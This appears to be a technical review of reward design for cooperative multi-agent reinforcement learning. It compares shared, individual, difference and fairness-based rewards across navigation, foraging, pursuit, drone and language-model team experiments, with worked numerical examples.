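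Agents trained with rankings from GPT-4o reached the best possible return within 250,000 training steps. VDN and QMIX learned slowly from the sparse team reward and needed several hundred thousand more steps before they improved much. Rankings from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't produce a useful policy in this task.

Ranking each pair several times helped. In a simulation where each ranking was correct 80% of the time, four rankings per pair were enough to reach optimal returns. At 70% accuracy, one ranking per pair failed, while four produced some useful policies. These results come from three runs per setting, and current language models are much stronger than the ones in the experiment.

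This method is not guaranteed to preserve the team's objective. If there is no discounting and the agent never stands still, its rewards add up to its final score minus its initial score. The agent therefore learns to reach states that the language model ranks highly, whether or not they lead to more arrivals.

### A wrong counterfactual

Replaying an episode without A takes a lot of computation, so a designer might delete A from the recorded result instead. This reverses the incentive. If A blocked the corridor, the record shows one arrival, and deleting A leaves none, so A earns 1/4 − 0 = 1/4. If A yielded, the record shows three arrivals with or without A, so A earns 0. The method fails because it still counts B, C and D as stuck behind A after A has been deleted. The difference reward then equals A's individual reward divided by four.

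Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by also resetting everything that the agent could have affected. In a team of 100, the designer would delete the arrivals of A, B, C and D together, which leaves A with a reward of 0.03 for yielding and 0.01 for blocking. A again has an incentive to yield, and the arrivals of the other 96 agents still cancel out. This method requires no simulator, but the designer has to know which agents A can affect.

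A learned critic can be wrong in a similar way. If it overestimates the values of yielding and blocking by the same amount, the error cancels. But if it underestimates the value of yielding by 0.6 and estimates blocking correctly, A learns to block.

Freed and colleagues found signs of such errors when they ran COMA on the paired task with eight agents. Three simpler methods without special credit assignment outperformed it, including one that was also trained only on the team reward. When they gave COMA a separate critic for each agent's reward, it made no progress. They suspect that COMA relies too heavily on its critic's estimates, whereas the simpler methods make more use of the rewards that agents actually receive. COMA's success in StarCraft is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in navigation.

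### A wrong dependence graph

Leaving a necessary link out of a dependence graph can change what the agents learn, while including an unnecessary one only adds noise. For example, if the graph has no links from A to B, C and D, A's update counts only A's own arrival, and A learns to block the others.

Le and Ta prove that the error in the gradient is small if the approximate graph fits some model of the environment that is close to the true one. If the two models' predictions differ by at most ε, the error is of order

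$$\frac{B_j\,\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where B_j limits how strongly the agent's log-probabilities respond to changes in its policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the part of this that depends on γ is 9,900, so the guarantee means little unless the model is extremely accurate.

Blocking may be especially hard to detect with the learned graph. Le and Ta acknowledge that their method can fail because it looks for effects of an agent's actions and ignores effects of its state. An agent stopped in a corridor affects others mainly by being there. Once it always stays still, its action is easy to predict from its own position, and observing the agents stuck behind it doesn't improve the prediction. The method could then drop the link the agent needs in order to learn to move.

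The theory also assumes that each agent can tell from its local state which other agents can affect it. An agent that can't see around a corner may not know this, and Le and Ta leave open what happens then.

### Help that nobody sees or uses

The language-model method has a related weakness, because it gives an agent that stands still a reward of zero. If A backs out of the corridor and waits, it can earn something for backing out but nothing for waiting. If A stops in the corridor, it isn't penalised for staying there.

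Even an exact counterfactual gives little credit for help that teammates can't yet use. In the key task of Malenfant and Richards, dropping the key helps only if the partner finds it and opens its door. If a newly trained partner does this 1% of the time, dropping the key has an expected value of 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 under the fraction reward for two agents. Subtracting a baseline can remove noise around this value, but it can't increase the value. The partner also can't practise using the key unless someone drops it.

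This may be partly why COMA, VDN and QMIX all did worse than random agents in that task. COMA has a further difficulty once an agent almost never drops the key. The estimated value of the agent's usual action is then close to the baseline, so the advantage is near zero, and the agent rarely tries dropping the key. A central critic could in principle detect that the key had changed hands, but it can learn the value of that only from episodes in which the partner then uses the key.

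## Do agents learn better from shared or from individual rewards?

An individual reward avoids most of the noise in a shared one, but it gives an agent nothing for helping others. Several experiments have trained the same agents on both kinds of reward, and neither kind worked better in all of them. None used only the fraction of agents that arrive as the shared reward. Most used the sum or average of the agents' individual rewards, which may depend on food, damage or distance. The experiments also define individual rewards in two different ways. Some reward every agent for its own contribution, while others reward one winner and give its helpers nothing.

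### Collecting food

Le and Ta got opposite results from two versions of Level-Based Foraging, the food-collecting game in which they tested their dependence graphs. Agents can pick up a food item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. The local reward divides each item's value among the agents that picked it up, according to their levels, and the global reward is the sum of all agents' local rewards.

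In three standard scenarios with three or four agents, agents generally learned faster from local rewards than from a global reward. On a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and four food items, every method that used the global reward performed poorly. With four agents and three items, MAPPO found the best policy from the global reward, but more slowly and less consistently than from local rewards.

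In three other scenarios, every item takes at least two agents to lift. Local rewards failed in two of these, whether the agents used MAPPO, IPPO or independent Q-learning. The averages over all six scenarios don't show this split. IPPO averaged 0.66 with local rewards and 0.68 with the global reward, while MAPPO averaged 0.58 with local rewards and 0.77 with the global reward.

However, Le and Ta also changed the reward rule in the cooperative scenarios. Only the highest-level agent among those lifting an item receives a reward, which leaves the global reward unchanged. Both failures occurred in teams of two, where the lower-level agent receives nothing whatever it does and so can't learn to help from its own reward. Local rewards worked better with three agents, perhaps because the middle agent can receive a reward by lifting food with the lowest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that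 individual rewards fail whenever a task takes two agents. To test that, Le and Ta would have to keep the ordinary reward rule and require two agents for every item.

### Catching a faster target

A chase poses a similar problem, because the agent that makes the capture may depend on help from the others. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader that steers away from them. (The result first appeared in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021).) The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one. Under the individual reward, a pursuer receives the 50 only if it catches the evader itself. Under the shared reward, each pursuer receives the sum of all three pursuers' rewards.

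In both cases the pursuers learned separately with DDPG, a policy-gradient method for continuous actions such as steering. Training lasted 125,000 episodes, during which the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's.

Pursuers that are faster than the evader can catch it by heading straight for it. Once they were no faster than the evader, the success rate under the individual reward dropped quickly. Under the shared reward, it held up until the pursuers were only half as fast as the evader. Two of the pursuers learned to drive the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. Under the individual reward, those two would have earned nothing for this.

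Grupen also tried making all three pursuers follow the same policy while keeping the shared reward. The pursuers' success then fell sharply once their speed dropped below 0.9 times the evader's, because they could no longer take on different roles, even though the shared reward made doing so worthwhile.

### Drones on a growing map

In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, Li and Li (2026) got much better results from individual rewards than from shared ones. A journal accepted the work in December 2024, so the experiments are older than the 2026 date suggests. In each mission, tasks are scattered over a grid, and there are as many drones as tasks. A task takes one to five steps of work, and several drones can work on it at once. The mission succeeds if the drones finish every task and have enough charge left to fly home.

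After each step, drone k receives the individual reward

$$r_k = \begin{cases} e_k + \alpha\mu_k & \text{all tasks are finished and every drone can get home,}\\ e_k - \beta & \text{all tasks are finished but some drone can't get home,}\\ e_k & \text{some tasks are unfinished.}\end{cases}$$

Here e_k is the amount of work the drone has just done, μ_k is its remaining charge as a fraction of a full battery, and α and β are weights. The battery bonus depends on the whole team finishing, so this reward isn't purely individual. The shared reward in *Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Execution in Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2024) gives every drone the same number, based on progress on all tasks and the remaining charge of all drones.

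Each drone trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. On a 5-by-5 grid with two to ten drones, shared and individual rewards led to similar success rates, which rose towards 100% as Li and Li added tasks and drones. Drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps, especially with six or eight tasks.

Li and Li then scaled up from 10 drones on a 5-by-5 grid to 26 on an 8-by-8 grid. The success rate stayed close to 100% with individual rewards but dropped drastically with the shared reward, under which missions ran close to the 600-step limit.

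The grid and the fleet grew together, so it is hard to tell which caused the failure. Going from two to ten drones on the small grid had not hurt performance under the shared reward, probably because a denser grid gives untrained drones more chances to find work. The success rate also exaggerates the decline, since a mission succeeds only if the drones finish every task. If they complete each task independently with 97% probability, they complete a ten-task mission 74% of the time and a 26-task mission only 45% of the time. Li and Li also tuned the training settings on the individual reward, which may have put the shared reward at a disadvantage.

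Separate networks may have made the shared reward harder to learn from too. In the earlier example of 100 agents comparing two actions, the team needed about 10,000 episodes in total because each agent had to learn its own answer. Suppose instead that the agents are interchangeable and train one network. If each picks an action at random, the number trying the new one typically varies by about 5 between episodes, which shifts the fraction reward by 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. The noise is still 0.05, so the team needs

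$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.01}\right)^2 = 100$$

episodes. Individual rewards would still be faster, but with one network and independent arrivals, the shared reward no longer needs more episodes as the team grows. Le and Ta's agents shared a network, whereas Li and Li's drones did not.

### Cars that can't see each other

An older set of experiments, in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), compared the two rewards with and without communication. The paper introduced IC3Net, in which all agents run copies of one recurrent network. At each step, an agent receives its own observation and a message computed from the average of the other agents' internal states. Each agent also has a gate, a yes-or-no action that determines whether its own state goes into the other agents' averages. The experiments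 compared IC3Net with three versions that lacked the gate, the individual reward, communication or some combination of these.

In their traffic task, cars follow fixed routes through one or more junctions and can only accelerate or brake. A car observes its own location, its route and its last action, but it can't see other cars ahead. It loses 10 for each collision it is in, and 0.01 per step multiplied by the time it has spent on the road. The shared reward is the average over all cars. An episode counts as a success if there are no collisions, and all results are averages of five runs:

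| Version | Reward | Communication | Easy, up to 5 cars | Medium, up to 10 cars | Hard, up to 20 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRIC | Individual | No | 29.8% | 3.4% | 35.0% |
| IC | Shared | No | 30.2% | 3.4% | 47.0% |
| CommNet | Shared | Yes | 93.0% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| IC3Net | Individual | Yes | 93.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |

(Without communication, the medium level was harder than the hard one because cars arrived more often.)

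Singh and colleagues kept IC3Net's gate open in this task, so its cars always communicated, like CommNet's. The two therefore differed only in their reward, and the gap of 35 percentage points at the medium level is good evidence that agents learn better from individual rewards.

The comparison is harder to interpret in their predator-prey task, where ten predators search a 20-by-20 grid for a stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and earns 0.05 per step afterwards. IC3Net took 52.4 steps on average and CommNet took 76.5, out of a maximum of 80. But IC3Net's predators could close their gates, so the difference might have come from either the reward or the communication. In an extra run with individual rewards and the gate always open, predators took 50.2 steps, so the improvement came from the reward. With three or five predators on smaller grids, IC3Net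 and CommNet were almost tied.

Singh and colleagues tried a cooperative version, where each predator at the prey earns 0.05 times the number of predators there. On the largest grid, IC3Net's reward was 21.1 and CommNet's was 20.0. The smaller gap makes sense because a predator's reward now rises when its teammates arrive. However, these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which measure steps rather than reward.

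### Does a larger team learn less?

Sharing rewards can help agents discover actions that earn nothing by themselves. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, built a small task with four places. Visiting one place makes a reward of 1 available at another, and the other two places are useless. In a team of n agents, each agent receives the average of their individual rewards, so an agent that visits the first place earns 1/n if one teammate is collecting the reward at that moment.

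The agents learned independently by Q-learning. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns, and the values they learned for different actions became more alike. A fairer test of individual rewards would compare the pair with two agents that each received only its own reward, because adding a partner to a lone agent changes the number of agents as well as the reward.

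Radke and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO agents in two larger games. In Cleanup, each apple gives a reward of 1, but apples grow well only if agents clean a nearby river. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In Neural MMO, agents get a reward for raising the lower of their food and water stocks, and teams of two to four did best.

Some of the decline in larger Cleanup teams would probably occur even with perfect learning, since the map doesn't grow with the team and the reward is an average. But in a team of six, three agents became cleaners, and two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. This duplication is better evidence than the decline itself that the agents had trouble learning from the shared reward.

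Ben-Gal and Tong tested the effect of noise more directly by comparing the shared reward with an estimated difference reward in teams of language models. In teams of nine, they put three identical copies of an agent in the same team and trained each copy on a different signal, which removed differences in luck between teams. The copy trained on the difference reward beat the one trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a less noisy signal had brought no improvement. These results support the theory that noise matters more in larger teams, but the experiments didn't test purely individual rewards.

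### When does an individual reward point the wrong way?

Shared rewards do not always work better when one agent's success depends strongly on another's actions. They did better in the chase, but individual rewards did better in the traffic task with communication, even though every car's safety depends on the others. This is because, unlike in the chase, a car that causes a collision usually suffers from it too.

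Suppose an action changes an agent's own reward by a and its teammates' combined reward by b. The individual reward counts only a, while a summed reward counts a + b. In the corridor example and the tasks above, the immediate effects are roughly:

| Action | Own reward, a | Teammates' reward, b | Does the individual reward favour it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A backs out of the corridor and misses its goal | −1 | +3 | No |
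| The lower-level agent helps lift food, and only the winner gets paid | 0 | Positive | No |
| A pursuer drives the evader to a teammate | About 0 | +50 | No |
| A car avoids hitting another car | +10 | +10 | Yes |
| A drone does one step of work | +1 | About 0 | Yes |

When shared and individual rewards favour the same action, agents usually learn it faster from the individual reward because it is less noisy. When the rewards favour different actions, more training on the individual reward won't help agents learn the one the shared reward favours. In navigation, individual rewards should therefore work well when agents mostly need to avoid collisions, but badly when one has to give up its goal or wait for others to pass.

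A StarCraft battle fits this explanation, even though the units need to fight together. Singh and colleagues pitted ten marines against three stronger enemies. Without communication, the marines won 74.6% of battles with individual rewards and 51.8% with the shared one. With communication, the figures were 87.4% and 88.0%. The individual reward included a large bonus for each marine if the team won, so it already encouraged them to cooperate.

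Searching for an enemy on a 50-by-50 map gave a much larger difference. Ten communicating medics succeeded in 64.2% of episodes with individual rewards, but only 9.2% with the shared reward. Singh and colleagues suggest that medics with the shared reward gathered in one place before searching, based on similar behaviour in the predator-prey task. The shared reward didn't tell them which medic had covered new ground. (IC3Net's gate may have contributed here, since CommNet didn't have one.)

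Small teams whose members don't get in each other's way should learn about equally well from either reward. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, found this in a two-player version of Space Invaders, where each player received either its own points or the sum of both players' points. The choice of reward made little difference to MAPPO, with or without memory, or to independent learners. The players could move past each other and didn't need to coordinate, and including one teammate's points adds only modest noise to the reward.

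In the hard traffic task without communication, the shared reward led to more successes than the individual one (47.0% against 35.0%), which is harder to explain. Singh and colleagues think the shared reward better indicated overall performance when cars had no information about each other. But the same argument would apply to the easy and medium levels, where the two rewards performed almost equally well.

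Le and Ta also found exceptions in SMAClite, a simplified StarCraft environment. Their individual reward credits each agent for the damage it causes and divides the reward for winning equally. With 25 marines against 30, MAPPO did better with the global reward, even though noise should be worst in a large team. This could be because agents with individual rewards compete for the large bonus for killing an enemy. In another battle, individual rewards did better. However, training was unstable in several battles, which Le and Ta attribute to settings they had copied from another environment.

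Some recent work trains language models on a shared reward without separating out each agent's contribution. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective signal. It cites earlier StarCraft results in which independent PPO learners with shared weights and only a team reward matched methods that assign credit to each agent. *s³* has eight teams attempt the same problem. It subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each team's reward, divides the result by their standard deviation, and trains every member of the team on that value. This removes the advantage of drawing an easy problem, but an agent can still get credit for having a good teammate.

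## What changes if arrivals are added up differently?

Each arrival adds 1/N to the fraction reward, whether it is the first or the last. An all-or-nothing reward is given only when the last agent arrives, while a reward for the best agent's result is given in full when the first one does. A reward for the slowest agent's progress changes only when that agent moves.

### One agent is stuck

Suppose A, B and C have clear routes to their goals, but D is stuck 40% of the way to its own. A can go straight to its goal or try to free D. If the rescue works, all four arrive, and if it fails, all four end up back where they started. The rewards then compare like this:

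| Reward | A's reward if A, B and C arrive | A's reward if A stops halfway | Chance of success above which A should try the rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 75% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Slowest agent's progress | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Best agent's result | 1 | 1 | Never worthwhile |
| Mixed reward, w = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 87.5% |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, A has no reason to go anywhere if nobody can free D. If a rescue has even a 1% chance of success, A should give up three certain arrivals to attempt it. This suits a convoy that is useless unless complete, but not a delivery fleet. If the reward is the best agent's result, A can stop as soon as it expects B or C to arrive. If it is the slowest agent's progress, A has to cover 40% of its route and gains nothing by going further.

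The rules also differ in how often an untrained team gets any reward. If each agent arrives by luck in 10% of episodes, a team of four gets some reward under the fraction rule in 34% of episodes, and a team of ten in 65%. The figures are the same for the best agent's result and, if w is below 1, for the mixed reward. All four agents arrive in only one episode in 10,000, and all ten in one in 10 billion, so a large team may never receive an all-or-nothing reward.

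Rewarding the slowest agent's progress helps less than one might expect, because untrained agents rarely all make progress in the same episode. If each agent independently has a 50% chance of ending up closer to its goal, every agent makes progress in about 6% of episodes with a team of four and about 0.1% with a team of ten.

Teams can also get stuck at a Nash equilibrium in which everyone stands still if the reward is all-or-nothing or depends on the slowest agent's progress. Under either reward, an agent gains nothing by going to its goal if a teammate stays at the start. The fraction reward gives each agent a reason to go to its goal whatever the others do, provided agents can't affect each other's routes.

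### Rewarding the slowest agent

Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated drones to fly through mazes to separate goals. The drones couldn't communicate. Their team reward at each step is

$$r^{\text{team}} = c_1 \min_i p_i - c_2\,\delta - c_3\,\frac{\Delta T}{T} + b.$$

Here p_i is drone i's progress towards its goal, from 0 to 1, and δ is the distance gap between the drones. ΔT is the difference between their arrival times and T is the length of the episode. The last term, b, includes bonuses when both drones have made good progress, are near their goals or have arrived, and a penalty for collisions. The c's are weights.

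The full reward adds both drones' individual rewards, which cover progress, exploration, collisions and arrival. These rewards give a drone a reason to move even when its partner stays still, so they remove the equilibrium in which neither moves.

The penalty for arriving at different times differs more from the fraction reward. Suppose one drone could arrive at step 100 but its partner can't arrive before step 300. The first drone can reduce the penalty by waiting outside its goal, although this doesn't help its partner. Waiting is useful if the drones have to start a job together, but otherwise it wastes time and battery.

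After 1,500 training episodes, both drones arrived in 80% of test episodes in one maze, compared with 55% for MAPPO and 50% for a plain version of the drones' learning algorithm. In an unseen maze, the figures were 75%, 30% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 episodes, so one episode changes the result by five percentage points.

It is hard to tell how much the reward contributed, because Su and Aouf also added several other mechanisms. One overrides a drone's policy when the drone gets trapped, and another trains the drones to imitate their own past successes. With either one missing, success stayed near zero for most of the first 800 episodes, so the reward alone didn't make successes common. They didn't test a different team reward or a team of more than two. In a team of 20, the other 19 agents would usually learn nothing about their own actions from the slowest agent's progress.

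### Rewarding only the best result

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, gave teams of language models the opposite kind of reward. Their team reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right),$$

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates. The cost depends on the whole team's use of tokens and lowers every agent's reward equally, so it isn't a private cost.

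They argue that averaging results over agents would reward each agent for its own correct answer. Agents would then tend to solve the problem separately and debate until they agreed. If the team is instead rewarded for its best result, extra agents raise the reward only if they contribute something.

Jha and colleagues didn't train a team on the average, so this argument is untested. They did compare the team reward with individual rewards in two tasks. In the first, each of four agents held one number, and an agent had to submit the full list in order. Success was 93% with the team reward and 13% with individual rewards. In the second, agents searched separate copies of a maze for the exit, and the two rewards gave similar results. But an average differs from an individual reward because an agent that passes on its number gains a quarter of the reward for each teammate that then gets the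 list right, so it has a reason to share.

Does the argument carry over to navigation? It can when all agents seek the same target. Suppose the target is at the end of one of four corridors, and each of four agents has time to search only one:

| Plan | Agents that arrive | Expected fraction | Expected best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each takes a different corridor | Always one | 1/4 | 1 |
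| All take the same corridor | All four, a quarter of the time | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The fraction reward does not distinguish between a plan that always finds the target and one that usually misses it. If only finding the target matters, the best agent's result is the better reward. If the finder has enough time to call the others over, splitting up scores higher under the fraction reward too.

The argument doesn't carry over when agents have different goals. In the tasks of Jha and colleagues, one agent's answer serves the whole team, so it is wasteful for four agents to work it out separately. In a delivery fleet, each agent has to deliver its own parcel. Rewarding the team for its best agent's result would give it full reward after one delivery. A would also get the same reward whether it blocked the corridor or let three teammates through, because at least one agent arrives either way.

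### When an arrival pays, and whom

Two rewards can count the same arrivals and still train very different teams. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* introduced AsynCoMARL, a method for agents that act at different times. In its main task, simulated satellites fly to assigned goals, and each waits a fixed number of steps between actions. Each agent's reward depends on its distance from its goal, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for collisions. The team reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, so it differs from the fraction reward R, although a one-time bonus of 5 per arrival adds up to 15R for three agents.

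The paper compared four versions of the payment with a team of three:

| Payment for reaching the goal | Who shares the rewards | All three arrive | Collisions per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 at every step spent there | All agents | 16% | 4.7 |
| 5 on arrival, then 0.5 per step | All agents | 45% | 1.6 |
| 5 on arrival only | All agents | 41% | 1.21 |
| 5 on arrival only | Agents active at that step | 97% | 0.45 |

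Once a satellite is at its goal, it adds 5 to the team reward at every step. According to the paper, these large, repeated rewards obscure the penalties the other satellites incur for colliding or drifting off course.

Repeating the arrival reward at every step also changes which behaviour is best, because it rewards the total time spent at goals rather than the number of arrivals. Suppose A can let B through by arriving 20 steps later than it otherwise would, and B then arrives with 15 steps left. With a repeated reward of 5 per step, the team loses 100 from A's delay and gains only 75 from B's arrival, so A should go first and leave B stranded. With a single reward of 5 per arrival, the team gains 5 from B's arrival, and A's delay reduces the total only through the distance term and any discounting.

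The largest improvement came from changing who shares the rewards. When all agents share, an agent that acts now receives a total that includes rewards from teammates that last acted some time ago. The paper calls this a lagged reward. When only active agents share, the total reflects actions taken at that step, which makes it easier for each agent to work out what its own action did. (The paper describes this rule in two ways, once as sharing among active agents and once as sharing among agents that communicate at that step.)

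The share of episodes in which all three agents arrived rose from 16% with repeated payments to 97% with the best version. The fraction of agents that arrived, R, rose less, from about 0.7 to 0.98. The paper also reports the average share of the episode that agents took to arrive, counting an agent that never arrived as 1. This was 0.33 with repeated payments, so at least 67% of agents arrived. At most 72% did, because at least one of the three was missing in 84% of episodes. For the best version, the fraction was between 97% and 99%. Most of the failed episodes with repeated payments were missing just one agent.

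Sharing rewards only among active agents weakens the incentive to help, because the agents no longer have a common payoff. If A backs out of a corridor and B arrives at a step when A isn't acting, A gets nothing for B's arrival. An agent also becomes inactive once it reaches its goal, so it gains nothing from later arrivals. The satellite task was unlikely to reveal this drawback. Its agents began at least 500 metres from each other and from their goals, specifically to prevent deadlock, so they seldom needed to give way for long. A task with narrow corridors might favour sharing among all agents.

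### Mixed rewards in simulators

Common simulators let designers choose how much of the reward to share, but their settings don't always correspond to the weight w on an agent's own arrival. In PettingZoo, the library that includes Simple Reference, the reward is local_ratio times a local part plus (1 − local_ratio) times a global part, and local_ratio is 0.5 by default. If both parts counted arrivals, A would block the four-agent corridor at this default, since it yields only when w is below 1/3.

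In Simple Spread, PettingZoo's version of the landmark-covering task, the global part of the reward depends on how far each landmark is from the nearest agent, and the local part is a penalty for collisions. Setting local_ratio to 0 therefore removes the collision penalty as well as making the agents more cooperative, while setting it to 1 removes any reason to go to a landmark.

In the navigation task in VMAS, a simulator for teams of robots, reward sharing is either on or off rather than weighted. By default, every agent is rewarded for the sum of all agents' progress towards their goals. With sharing off, each agent is rewarded only for its own progress. Both settings also include a small bonus given only while every agent is at its goal, and a collision penalty that applies only to the agents that collide. So even the "shared" setting includes an individual penalty, which can discourage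 an agent from helping.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving room

A mixed reward usually contains whatever the teammates actually earned, including the results of their mistakes. If A leaves a path clear and B hits a wall anyway, A's reward falls. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, replaced the teammates' actual rewards with the best rewards they could still have obtained:

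$$\tilde r_i = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\max_{a_j} r_j(s_i,a_i,a_j).$$

N_i is the set of agents within two grid moves of agent i, s_i is the situation as agent i sees it, and α is the weight on the neighbours. For each neighbour, the method tries all five actions that neighbour could take and keeps the highest reward. It considers one neighbour at a time because checking every combination of actions would take up to 5^n evaluations for n agents.

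In this task, an agent loses 0.070 for a step towards its goal, 0.075 for a step away from it or for waiting anywhere but its goal, and 0.5 for a collision. Suppose A has two equally short routes, and one of them blocks B. B's best possible reward for that step is −0.070 if A leaves its path open and −0.075 if A blocks it. With α = 0.5, A's reward is −0.070 for the route that leaves B's path open and −0.0725 for the route that blocks it, so A learns to leave room.

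Song and colleagues tuned α during training and ended up with 0.1675. They added the method to DHC, an existing path-finding system in which agents learn independently, and ran 200 tests per setting on maps where 30% of the cells were obstacles. In the two most crowded settings, 64 agents on a 40-by-40 map and 128 on an 80-by-80 map, success rose by more than 20%. The average number of steps also fell:

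| Map | Agents | DHC | DHC with shaping | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 by 40 | 4 | 64.15 | 50.36 | 21% |
| 40 by 40 | 64 | 179.69 | 151.02 | 16% |
| 80 by 80 | 4 | 114.69 | 92.14 | 20% |
| 80 by 80 | 128 | 213.75 | 193.50 | 9% |

Cooperation probably doesn't explain all of these reductions. Four agents on a large map rarely meet, yet they had the largest percentage reductions. Song and colleagues also slightly reduced the penalty for moving towards the goal compared with earlier work, and trained the network further each time they adjusted α. Either change could have helped agents find shorter routes on their own.

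The method is also too short-sighted to get an agent to clear a corridor. If A sits on its goal and blocks B, the shaped part of A's reward falls by 0.1675 × 0.005, or about 0.0008 per step, whereas leaving the goal would reduce A's reward by about 0.062 per step. A theorem in the paper shows that α = 0.5 can align an agent's interests with those of its neighbours, but it assumes that no agent has reached a goal yet, so it doesn't cover this case.

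### Who gives way?

The fraction reward is 3/4 no matter which of the four agents fails to arrive. In the corridor, the team's best policy is for A to always give way, so A never reaches its goal. This may not matter if the four agents are identical robots, but it does if each one carries a different customer's order.

Whether fairness lowers R depends on how starting positions are assigned. If the agents take turns starting in A's position, each arrives in 75% of episodes and R stays at 0.75. If A always starts there, A would have to block the corridor half the time to equalize arrival rates, which would give every agent a 50% arrival rate and lower R to 0.5.

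Even when every agent arrives, some may have travelled much further than others. Suppose two agents have to cover two goals. One assignment gives them journeys of 1 and 7, and the other gives them 5 each. Both assignments earn a fraction reward of 1. The first has a lower total distance, 8 compared with 10, but its longest journey is 7 rather than 5.

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared these two ways of assigning goals. During training, an agent's reward depended on its distance from its currently assigned goal, with a single payment for arrival and a penalty for collisions. One version also had a fairness reward that rose with

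$$F = \frac{\text{mean distance travelled}}{\text{standard deviation of distances} + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. After training, the agents had to choose goals themselves. Aloor and colleagues trained teams of three, then tested the policies on teams of up to ten, with 100 episodes per setting:

| Agents | Training | Agents that arrived | Fairness F | Total distance |
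| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Shortest total distance | 100% | 1.86 | 4.08 |
| 3 | Shortest longest journey | 100% | 2.11 | 4.06 |
| 3 | The same, plus fairness reward | 99.7% | 2.09 | 4.04 |
| 10 | Shortest total distance | 94.0% | 1.05 | 10.04 |
| 10 | Shortest longest journey | 96.6% | 1.30 | 10.58 |
| 10 | The same, plus fairness reward | 95.6% | 1.30 | 11.68 |

Averaged across teams of three, five, seven and ten agents, the version with the fairness reward was 21% fairer than the one trained for the shortest total distance, and its agents travelled 7% further. The extra distance increased with team size, from about zero for three agents to 16% for ten.

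For ten agents, the fairer assignment produced the whole improvement by itself, and adding the fairness reward only made the journeys longer. Aloor and colleagues saw why in tests on crowded maps, where agents sometimes loitered near the goals because travelling further brought their distances closer to their teammates'. This raised F without shortening any other agent's journey.

A measure based on delay is harder to raise in this pointless way if the agents are also penalized for time. In *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation*, Asano, Yonetani and colleagues (2023) defined a robot's delay as its travel time minus the time it would have taken with no other robots to avoid. They measured unfairness by the variance of the delays within a team. Their robots had separate goals and did not share a reward. Each received 3 for arriving, −10 for crashing and −0.1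 per time step.

Their method gives each robot an extra module that decides whether to move or wait. The module keeps a running estimate, called patience, of how much each robot has lost by cooperating. A robot earns more for waiting if its neighbours have been more patient than it has, and if waiting lets them make better moves. A robot that has given way several times is therefore more likely to go first at the next encounter.

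In one test, 12 robots started in the corners of a map with 25 obstacles and had to cross in the middle. Compared with robots that had only the ordinary navigation module, the variance of delays fell from 133.9 to 74.6 and the mean delay from 25.2 steps to 19.5. The share of episodes in which all robots arrived without a collision rose from 77.6% to 86.4%. The variance fell in every test that started in the corners, but not in every test with scattered starts and goals. With 16 robots and 25 obstacles, the variance rose slightly, from 20.9 to 22.0, and with eight robots and 50 obstacles it rose from 21.1 to 24.1. (These variances cover only successful episodes, so the methods being compared didn't necessarily succeed in the same ones.)

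Asano and colleagues also tried giving the robots a fixed order of priority, so that the same ones tended to give way regardless of how long they had waited. In the corner task, success fell from 86.4% to 62.8%. Taking turns was fairer in that task and got the whole team to its goals more often.

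## What do agents learn to say when they share one reward?

Under partial observability, an agent can help a teammate without moving, by telling it something it can't see. Suppose A and B each have a goal in one of eight cells, all equally likely. Each agent sees only the other's goal and gets one guess at its own, so without messages it succeeds 1/8 of the time. If A sends a truthful message that B understands, B's chance rises from 1/8 to 1, and the expected fraction reward rises by

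$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{8}\right)=\frac{7}{16}.$$

A's expected payoff under each reward is:

| Reward | Nobody speaks | Only A speaks | Both speak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual reward | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Fraction reward | 1/8 | 9/16 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Mixed reward, w = 0.5 | 1/8 | 11/32 | 1 |

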